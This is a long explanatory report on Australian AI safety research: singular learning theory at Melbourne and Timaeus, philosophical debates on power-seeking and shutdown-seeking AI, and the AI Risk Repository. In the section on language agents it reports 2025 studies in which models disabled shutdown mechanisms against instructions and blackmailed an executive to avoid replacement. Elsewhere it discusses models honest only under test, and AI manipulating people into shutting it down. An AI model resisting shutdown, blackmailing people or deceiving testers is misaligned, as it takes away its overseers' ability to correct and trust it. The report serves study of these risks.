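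Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in *Science* in 2024 that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Counting research on advertising and welfare debts as safety research could make a neglected problem look well staffed. The Australian government could repay the victims of Robodebt because it still controlled the scheme, but a society that had lost control of its AI systems might be unable to correct its mistakes.

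The broad definition of AI safety used here includes preventing present harms from AI, so the dispute is mainly about priorities. ADM+S contributes methods for outside auditing, evidence of harm, and research on who should be held responsible for it. Most of this work is AI ethics, and none of the projects described above tests whether a model would deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. Data donation would be poorly suited to such tests because it records only what a system does in ordinary use.

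Robodebt is still relevant to loss of control because it shows how institutions can fail to stop a harmful system that they fully control. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it running for almost three more years. A monitor that detects a dangerous AI system will do little good if the people it warns keep the system running.

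## The mathematics of neural network training at Melbourne, 2021 to 2026

From about 2021, mathematicians at the University of Melbourne studied how training gives a neural network its abilities. Daniel Murfet, a specialist in algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by equations), led the work. He and a colleague, Susan Wei, applied singular learning theory first to neural networks and then to alignment. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory over two decades.

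### The loss landscape

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the data for given parameter values. If a network had only two parameters, we could treat them as a position on a map and the loss as the height of the ground there. This surface is called the loss landscape. Developers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent, starting at a random spot and taking many small steps downhill, each worked out from a small sample of the data.

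Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Statisticians call a model regular if every change to its parameters changes its predictions, as in simple linear regression, and singular if some changes make no difference. Many standard theorems assume a regular model, so they do not hold for neural networks, but Watanabe's theory covers both kinds.

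The doubling trick works almost everywhere in the landscape, so it reveals little about any particular solution. An ignored neuron is more informative, because a network that ignores three neurons has more freedom to vary than one that uses them all, and in that sense is simpler. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that the theory centres on how solutions differ in the amount of this freedom, or "degeneracy", they have, and how learning trades it against accuracy.

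### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's effective complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it through volume. Take a point at the bottom of a valley and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance, ε, of the lowest. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks too, and in the simplest cases

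$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings are nearly as good as the best one. λ is $d/2$ in a regular model with $d$ parameters, but it can be much lower in a singular model.

Two tiny models show the difference. Suppose the right output is always 0. An ordinary model multiplies one input by $w_1$ and an unrelated input by $w_2$, then adds the results. With suitably scaled inputs, its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 0 only if both weights are 0, so the model has a single best point. A two-layer network instead multiplies a single input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Its loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, which is 0 if either weight is 0, so its best points form a cross.

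For the ordinary model, the settings within tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. The power of ε is 1, so λ is 1, as the $d/2$ rule predicts. For the network, the settings within tolerance are those where the product of the weights is no larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area is

$$V(\varepsilon)=4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

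The power of ε is now 1/2, so λ is 1/2. The logarithm comes from the extra room where the arms of the cross meet, and it changes much more slowly than the square root.

| Tolerance ε | Share of settings within tolerance: $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Share of settings within tolerance: $w_1^2w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The network has two parameters, but its λ is the same as that of a regular model with one.

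### Why learning should happen in stages

A Bayesian learner starts with some degree of belief in every parameter setting and shifts its belief towards the settings that predict the data well. Each region of the landscape has a free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy ends up with most of the belief. Watanabe proved that, for a region whose best point is $w^*$,

$$F_n\approx n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

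Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss per example at the best point, so the first term is the total loss on the data. The second term is a penalty for complexity. With 1,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 6.9, so the penalty is 3.45 for a region with λ of 1/2 and 6.9 for a region with λ of 1. If both fit the data equally well, the simpler region is about 32 times as probable. The formula omits some smaller terms, which can matter when there are few examples.

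Doubling the data roughly doubles the total error but adds only 0.69λ to the penalty. With few examples, a crude solution with a low λ can therefore have lower free energy than a complex, accurate one. As examples accumulate, the crude solution's extra error grows until the accurate solution has the lower free energy. Belief then moves quickly from one region to the other. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, and water turning to ice at a particular temperature is a familiar example.

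Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this prediction on a small network that researchers at Anthropic had designed. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time. It compresses them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the original six. We can draw an arrow on a page to show how the network stores each input. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

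| Solution | Average loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon has to fix three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. The two free energies are equal when

$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n+2.75$$

The 2.75 reflects the learner's starting beliefs, which favour small weights. The solution is $n=601$. The formula gives odds of about 34 to 1 for the pentagon at 400 examples and about 39 to 1 for the hexagon at 800. When the team sampled settings in proportion to a Bayesian learner's belief, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

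This is good evidence for the formula, but developers do not train networks in a Bayesian way. When the team trained the same network by gradient descent, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and estimates of λ rose with each drop. The level periods matched solutions the team had already identified, but the team never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues proposed that each sudden drop in ordinary training has an underlying Bayesian transition. Their calculations supported this for most of the drops they saw and were inconclusive for two.

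### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of network, and one such calculation can take up a whole doctorate. When Murfet first looked at the theory, he was very pessimistic about measuring λ in large networks. Wei and Edmund Lau, Murfet's doctoral student, tried a cheap sampling method anyway. It starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes small training steps with random noise added, while a constant pull keeps the weights from wandering too far. The estimate is

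$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=\frac{n}{\log n}\left[\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\right]$$

where $\overline{L_n(w)}$ is the average loss along the way. If many directions are flat, the weights can wander without much increase in loss, and the estimate is low. For example, if a network has a million training examples and its loss rises by 0.001 on average, the estimate is about 72. Researchers call this the local learning coefficient because it describes the landscape around one trained network.

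Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, simplified networks for which the Japanese mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently worked out the true values of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The team also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Larger training steps, smaller batches of images and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have revealed the differences between them.

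### Stages in a small language model

The group next looked for stages in the training of language models, an approach it called developmental interpretability. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network, and this version follows the network's structure as it forms. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (first titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about three million parameters. They estimated λ at many points during training and marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off. After setting the boundaries, they checked what the model had learned in each stage.

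| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next word fragment from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four fragments, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the team could find |

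Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the model developed a basic form of in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. For example, if a rare surname has appeared once, the model can complete it the next time. Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages.

The team also studied a model with about 50,000 parameters that had to work out a numerical rule from examples. Late in training, its predictions kept improving on typical examples but got worse on unusually large numbers. A developer who watched only the average test score would have missed this.

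λ also fell during some stages, including the third stage of the language model, although the standard account of stages predicts that it should rise. Hoogland and colleagues say they have no full theoretical explanation. They also present their evidence as a correlation: changes in λ coincided with changes in the model, but the experiments did not show that one caused the other.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured λ for one attention head at a time, because a single value for a whole network cannot show which part is changing. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier fragments to use. They studied the same kind of model and froze most of it for each measurement. Heads with the same job had similarly shaped λ curves, so a standard clustering program could sort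 them by type from the curves alone. λ was lower for heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, than for heads that memorised many phrases.

The team could also change the data used for the measurement. Two heads that completed repeated patterns had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a much higher λ on computer code. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model did worst on text full of punctuation and special characters, which supported the prediction. The team also used the measurements to find a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in different layers work together to predict longer phrases.

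### Larger models and training data

In 2025 and 2026 the researchers turned to how training data affects a model's structure. They first used the theory to explain why some models find a general rule and later abandon it. Timaeus, a non-profit that grew out of the Melbourne work, describes an experiment in its review of 2024 in which models learned from a fixed set of numerical tasks. Models given few tasks memorised the answers, while those given many learned a general method. Those given an intermediate number learned the general method first and then switched to memorising. Estimates of λ for the memorised solution rose with the number of tasks, so the added complexity of memorising eventually outweighed the reduction in errors.

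A newer measure, the "susceptibility", describes how a part of the model would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 groups of text patterns that people could interpret. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, an established interpretability tool. This overlap is encouraging because the two methods work so differently, but the unmatched groups could be either real discoveries or noise. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) continues this work on large models.

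Data attribution aims to identify which training examples are responsible for a particular output. The usual method relies on the curvature of the loss landscape, and its calculation fails where the landscape is flat. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory for Interpretability* presents an alternative based on singular learning theory, which can use the same noisy sampling as the estimate of λ. If the loss on a training example and the loss on an output tend to rise and fall together as the sampling changes the weights, the example probably influenced the output.

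*Patterning* (2026) reverses the process by choosing training data to produce a desired structure. In a small language model, giving some examples more weight made the circuit for in-context learning form earlier or later. In a second experiment, models had to judge whether brackets were balanced, a task that two algorithms could solve. The researchers chose which algorithm a model learned by changing the data. This is the group's most direct evidence that the theory can help to control a model as well as describe it.

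### The argument for alignment

Developers align a model mainly by choosing what to train it on, and then test how it behaves. Two models can do equally well on every test while using different algorithms, and the difference may appear only in untested situations. For example, one model might be honest in general and another honest only when it detects a test. Timaeus wants to trace the whole path from training data, through the loss landscape and the course of training, to the model's final algorithm.

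If this succeeds, researchers could notice when a dangerous ability begins to form, or adjust the data so that a safer algorithm forms instead. If the model that is honest only under test had the same training loss as the honest one but a lower λ, the free-energy formula would favour it, and developers would know that more of the same data would not solve the problem.

Timaeus has also worked on nearer-term applications with the UK AI Security Institute. One project is on whether λ can distinguish a model that understands a test from one that has memorised the answers. Another is on how far a thief could compress a stolen model, which affects how hard it is to smuggle the model out of a data centre.

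The experiments above show that the methods can find and influence simple structures, such as a rule for brackets, but none of them tested for deception or a hidden goal. An intention to deceive may have no single location in a network, and nobody yet knows what its λ curve would look like.

### Doubts and replies

Murfet accepts that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification. The evidence for it so far is experimental. The toy network passed through the solutions that the theory identified, and small language models developed in stages. *Patterning* also assumes that the step is valid, so its success is some further evidence that it is.

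Filan pointed out that the loss of a large language model falls smoothly during training, with no obvious jumps. Murfet answered that a large model learns many things at once. While one structure forms suddenly, the model may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the jump does not show in the average loss. The separate histories of the attention heads support this, and Murfet reported similar stages in early work on a model with 160 million parameters. But the answer makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no jump can always look for one in a smaller part of the network. Murfet told Filan that it was still unclear how important phase transitions are in very large models.

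The estimates may also be inaccurate. A method that is accurate for deep linear networks may not be accurate for real networks, which are more degenerate. In the toy network, the method sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible for λ, until the team adjusted the method's settings. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates but not their exact values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on the true values for some small networks. These limits could expose estimates that are too high but not ones that are too low.

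Computation has proved less of an obstacle than the group feared. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples are often enough for consistent results, even in models with billions of parameters. In a talk summarised in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, Ronan Hitchcock described the success of such sampling in very large networks as poorly understood and in several respects surprising. Rough estimates may be good enough to show that something changed during training, but they would be a poor basis for a safety rule that banned models above a certain value.

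Critics also question what one can infer from a low λ about the things people care about. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse published a criticism of the theory in 2023, and Filan asked Murfet a related question. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the theory shows that error on new examples exceeds its minimum by about $\lambda/n$, so simpler solutions generalise better, but it does not show that they generalise in the way a developer wants. Murfet replied that the theory might still predict which of two very different solutions training will favour, although this is harder when they are far apart in the landscape.

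Another speaker at Sydney, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, said that the theory does not by itself explain how the structure of a computation appears in the geometry. So researchers who see λ change still need other tools to find out what the network has learned. This limits the use of λ as a warning, since many changes during training are harmless.

### From Melbourne to Timaeus and Resolution

Interest in the theory spread through events in 2023, including a conference in Berkeley and a hackathon in Melbourne. Timaeus started that October with four people and US$145,000. According to its launch announcement, Murfet was research director while still at the university, and Jesse Hoogland, who had studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, was executive director. By early 2025, Timaeus had eight staff and about US$2.5 million for the year.

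Murfet gave up a tenured post in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. In June 2026 he and other leaders of Timaeus joined Geoffrey Irving and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a non-profit based in Berkeley. The founders see their approaches as complementary. Singular learning theory might show when and how to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for, which Irving's work on scalable oversight is meant to determine.

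The next month the American funder Coefficient Giving committed US$160 million to Resolution, and the funder's chief executive called this its largest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that US$52 million of this depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The remaining US$108 million still exceeds the seven-year budget of ADM+S.

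### What continues in Australia

Some Resolution researchers work remotely from Melbourne, but most of the people who began the work have left the university. Wei had moved across the city to Monash University by 2024, and Lau had joined the UK AI Security Institute by late 2025. Liam Carroll, who wrote a master's thesis on phase transitions under Murfet in 2021, now works at the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit. According to the institute's page *Liam Carroll*, Timaeus helps to fund his post, in which he uses the theory to develop tools for checking that AI systems are safe.

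The largest recent gathering in Australia was a programme on the mathematics of AI safety, held at the University of Sydney from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Murfet, Wei and the Sydney mathematician Geordie Williamson ran it at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, which listed Murfet under the University of Melbourne although he had left months earlier. The organisers thought many mathematicians wanted to contribute but did not know where to start, and hoped to give them clear questions to work on.

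The speakers came from several branches of alignment research. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke about interpretability, and Marcus Hutter gave two lectures on universal AI. Vanessa Kosoy gave a series of talks on the theory of agents and argued that aligning a superintelligence will require much more mathematical and philosophical rigour. Chris Elliott presented work with Timaeus that extends Watanabe's ideas to reinforcement learning and includes experiments testing the learning coefficient in that setting. Most of the group's earlier experiments had used networks that learn to predict data, but developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train AI agents.

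## Philosophers on AI catastrophe and shutdown, 2022 to 2025

The Melbourne mathematicians hoped to find out a trained network's goals by studying how training shapes it. Around the same time, a few philosophers in Australia asked how dangerous an AI system would be if nobody knew its goals, and which goals or designs would make it safer.

In 2023 J. Dmitri Gallow and Simon Goldstein worked at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at the Australian Catholic University (ACU), and Pamela Robinson was a postdoctoral fellow at ANU. Gallow and Robinson were also associated with the MINT Lab. Gallow, Goldstein and Goldstein's co-author Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University in New Jersey, held fellowships that year from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The published papers are a less reliable guide to where people worked. Goldstein and Robinson's paper on shutdown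 gives Robinson's address as the University of Hong Kong but lists a University of British Columbia email address.

### Would an agent with random desires seek power?

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a superintelligent machine might have the sole goal of calculating the digits of π. He also argued that some means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any goal. The machine would therefore tend to pursue them, and people might be in its way. Bostrom suggested that the default outcome was existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

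Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, published in 2024, grants the first claim and tests the second:

1. If nobody has designed the machine's desires, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires.
2. The machine chooses whatever it expects to satisfy those desires best.
3. Power might be useful to the machine, but this does not show that it will pursue power. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but does not try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and would probably fail.
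4. We should therefore ask which choices random desires tend to favour. Gallow finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and, in many cases, towards keeping the same desires.
5. None of these amounts to a bias towards power, resources or survival.
6. Random desires therefore do not make catastrophe the default outcome on their own.

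A short version of one of Gallow's examples shows the first two biases. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. If it survives, it gets the same choice once more. There are five possible endings, two of which are deaths. Suppose the strength of the agent's desire for each ending is drawn independently from the same bell curve, so it is as likely to want death as anything else.

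| Plan | Chance of dying | Chance that this is the agent's best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 0% | 36% |
| Play once, then take the safe option | 17% | 33% |
| Play twice | 31% | 31% |

Between any two of these plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. The safe plan is the most likely of the three because it involves no chance. But the other two plans both begin with a round of roulette, so the agent plays the first round 64 per cent of the time. A bias towards having more choices later can therefore make an agent less likely to protect its life.

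The bias towards keeping desires works similarly. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, while one that changes them will always take the first prize. There are then three possible endings, each equally likely to be the best, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them. The ANU theorists had likewise found that a "realistic" agent protects its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

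When Gallow posted a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?* online in 2023, a reader objected that most agents with random goals would gain technology and resources early and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin by seeking power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and it was unclear which effect would be stronger. The reader answered that Bostrom's argument is about first steps, not complete plans, and that nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology even if any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred.

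Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the most developed answer to Gallow. Tarsney defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including uncertain ones. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. Survival is usually such a position, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all it could do if it were dead.

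However, many positions cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent in one position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another position, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get something it likes. An agent that likes only one prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney concludes that the theory may be uninformative about an agent surrounded by strong rivals, but more informative about one with a good chance of near-absolute power.

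Gallow and Tarsney get different results largely because they define outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent can reach the same outcome with or without seizing power. Gallow treats these as two outcomes, because the agent may care how it got there. For example, an agent working on π might prefer not to interrupt that work to seize power. Gallow's assumption is more realistic, but it also allows for an agent that enjoys seizing power, and Tarsney sees no reason to think an aversion to power is more likely than an attraction to it.

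Neither paper shows that a real system's desires would be random, and developers do not choose them at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent could want some power without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. For example, most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank to get money.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take the danger of power-seeking more or less for granted and look for a goal that would avoid it. They propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down:

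1. Goals that match human values are hard to define, and a capable system may pursue a badly defined goal in dangerous ways.
2. Shutdown is easier to define. The goal could be to use less than a set amount of computing power, and developers could reward the system in training for pressing an off button.
3. A system that has shut down can do no further harm. One that wants at least a thousand paperclips might keep gathering resources in case it had miscounted.
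4. Developers can block access to the off button until the system has done useful work.
5. If the system learns to get past the barrier, it will use that ability to shut itself down.
6. The system is therefore useful while people control it and harmless once they do not.

For example, developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. If the system shuts down before finishing its work, they learn that it can hack. Hutter's group at ANU suggested a similar tripwire, using negative rewards, in a 2016 paper that Goldstein and Robinson cite.

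The main objection, from a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and others, is that a system whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by behaving so badly that they press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could learn from such a failure and try again. Developers could also shut the system down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, so that bad behaviour becomes a poor way to reach its goal. Another option is to use shutdown-seeking systems only during development, although the systems released to the public would then have no tripwire.

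This reply works if the bad behaviour is mild. In the paper's example, a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead. The reply is weaker if the first failure does lasting damage. A system that has learned to hack might find it easier to attack a hospital than to open the safe, and the slow shutdown would begin only after the attack. The fifth premise holds only if breaking through the barrier is the system's easiest route to shutdown, and developers would have to know that in advance.

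Elliott Thornley, another of the 2023 fellows, doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making three, but it would choose at random between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however many paperclips each produced. It would therefore sacrifice nothing to delay or hasten shutdown, which removes the motive for manipulation. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple reinforcement learning agents to behave this way.

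### Are agents built on language models safer?

A language agent repeatedly calls a language model to interpret its situation and make plans, and stores its goals and beliefs as ordinary text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, first published in 2023, start from the premise that the risk of losing control of a very capable system depends on how hard it is to align. They then argue that language agents make three parts of alignment easier:

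| Difficulty | Why a language agent should help |
|---|---|
| The reward leaves out something important | People can state the goal in words, and the model knows roughly what they mean |
| The system learns a different goal from the intended one | The goal is written down, so the system does not have to infer it from rewards |
| Nobody can tell what the system is trying to do | People can read its goals and plans |

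They conclude that a catastrophe is less likely if the first very capable systems are language agents. In an early version of the argument, they estimated that this would reduce the risk by about a factor of ten.

Yum objected in 2024 that an obedient agent is also more useful to people who want to cause harm, so better alignment could make the world more dangerous. Kirk-Giannini shares some of this concern but replies that the original argument covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. This answers the objection to the argument but leaves open whether language agents reduce the total risk.

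Readers of the online version raised a more damaging objection, that safety depends on the language model rather than the program around it. In the discussion, the authors maintained that an agent's design determines what its stored text does, so anyone who knows the design can work out the agent's goals. This is true only if the model reliably acts on the text.

In a 2025 study that Thornley cites, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested models as agents in fictional companies, where some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, although nobody had given them blackmail as a goal. These results show that specifying a harmless goal is not enough to make an agent safe, but they do not show how often such behaviour happens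 in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke it.

The third part of the argument has held up better. In the blackmail tests, researchers could often read the plan in the model's written reasoning, although a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences it. Developers have also changed how they make agents since 2023, when language agents mostly relied on models trained to imitate text and answer questions. By 2026 developers were also using reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, so a flawed reward can again teach an agent something that is not in its instructions.

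In June 2026 Thorstad still cited Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point that language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give people tumours for research. The refusal is evidence that the model knows the right answer, but the agents in the 2025 experiments could probably also have explained why blackmail is wrong. Goldstein has since made a gloomier case with Cappelen and Hawthorne. In a reply to critics, they argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, that instrumental convergence suggests these systems will seek power, and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. The evidence since 2023 supports keeping agents' goals and plans readable, but not a tenfold reduction in risk.

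### Whether AI systems could have welfare

The argument about language agents requires only that they behave as if they had beliefs and desires. But in a note to the published paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they are sympathetic to the idea that the agents really have them, which they develop in a separate paper, *AI Wellbeing*. On some theories, a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants, so an agent with real desires could have welfare even if it felt nothing. Anyone who thinks welfare requires feeling will reject this conclusion.

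Colin Klein, a philosopher at ANU, worked on the related question of AI consciousness with an international team led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. In 2023 the team drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked existing AI systems against it. They found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was.

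If AI systems can have welfare, shutdown-seeking AI raises an ethical problem that Goldstein and Robinson do not discuss. Developers would be creating a being that wants only to die, and would require it to work before they shut it down.

### The closure of the Dianoia Institute

ACU founded the institute in 2019 and recruited Stephen Finlay from the University of Southern California as its director. Finlay told the student newspaper Honi Soit that many staff had left tenured jobs after ACU promised them permanent research posts.

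In September 2023 ACU proposed closing the institute as part of cuts that also affected history, political science and religious studies. Its 15 researchers could apply for four new philosophy positions. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Abid Khan, said the changes would benefit staff and students by bringing research and teaching closer together, according to Times Higher Education's *Catholic university cuts ‘ability to engage with own heritage’* (2023).

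In October, Daily Nous' *ACU Finalizes Plan to Close Dianoia Institute of Philosophy* (2023) reported that the final plan would still close the institute and move the remaining staff to ACU's Institute for Religion and Critical Inquiry. A month later, ACU was advertising for a dean of theology and philosophy and describing both subjects as strategic priorities, according to Daily Nous' *ACU Brags about “Strategy Designed to Achieve Excellence” in Philosophy (updated)* (2023).

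The cuts were broad, which suggests that ACU was not singling out AI research, but they broke up one of the few groups of philosophers in Australia working on catastrophic risk. Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong, and Robinson left ANU for the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus. In November 2024 ACU announced, in a notice titled *Professor Stephen Finlay*, that the institute's founding director had left as well.

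## Queensland researchers and the cataloguing of AI risks, 2024 to 2026

Gallow, Goldstein and their critics argued about one danger, an AI system that seeks power. In 2024 a team from MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology), the University of Queensland and several other organisations tried to collect every danger named in any general list of AI risks. They used evidence synthesis, a method of finding, screening and combining existing studies by a stated procedure.

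*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presented a free database of 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The team wanted to give researchers, companies and regulators a common vocabulary, because two lists might use "privacy" for different problems or different words for the same problem. The journal version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) expanded the database to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

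### Finding and extracting the risks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI, a framework (or taxonomy or review), and a risk (or harm or hazard). The search retrieved more than 17,000 records.

Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions and ranks the records most likely to be relevant first. They planned to stop once they had met four conditions, including reading more than 10 per cent of the records, finding nothing relevant in 50 consecutive records, and having seen four papers they already knew to be relevant. The program had shown them only three of these papers, because a software fault had placed the fourth several thousand records further down. The researchers switched to a different learning model and found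 the missing paper almost immediately. They then followed up references and citations and asked experts what they had missed.

The team kept only documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They left out papers on a single category of risk, such as Dubber and Lazar's paper on military cyber agents, and lists for a single industry, such as medicine. The database can therefore omit a risk that only specialists have described.

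Five researchers copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording where they could. They extracted the risks from each framework separately, so the 1,725 entries include many versions of the same risk.

The team sorted the entries using "best fit" framework synthesis. They chose an existing classification, tried to place the risks in it, changed the categories to fit the risks that were left over, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but the first classification influences the final one.

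### Two classifications

The team found that some frameworks described how a risk arises and others described the harm it does, so they made two taxonomies. They developed the causal taxonomy starting from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" option for unclear cases.

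The domain taxonomy began with a 2022 list of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The team added the last of these because the 2022 list had no place for many of the risks that alignment researchers study. The domains had 23 subdomains in the 2024 version, and the team later added a 24th for risks from interactions between AI systems.

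Suppose somebody uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The table compares this with a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake:

| | Fake news for political gain | Wrong polling date |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | After deployment | After deployment |
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | Misinformation |
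| Subdomain | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | False or misleading information |

Some risks, such as fake news, are harder to classify. Fake news also spreads misinformation, and if it targeted one politician, a coder might put it under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". The team chose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry, and usually only one person made the choice. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the same risks in the same way, which is a significant gap in a project meant to standardise vocabulary.

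### What the frameworks cover

The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. More than three-quarters of the frameworks discuss AI system safety, failures and limitations, but this domain includes ordinary unreliability as well as misalignment. In the 2024 version, 59 per cent of frameworks covered unreliable systems and 46 per cent covered AI pursuing its own goals. Unfair discrimination was the most commonly covered subdomain, at 63 per cent.

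Only 7 per cent of the 74 frameworks in the 2026 version mention risks from interacting AI systems, and two mention the welfare of AI systems. Risks that arise before deployment make up 13 per cent of the entries, compared with 62 per cent for those that arise afterwards. Slattery and colleagues worry that this imbalance could distract people from dangers in the development process.

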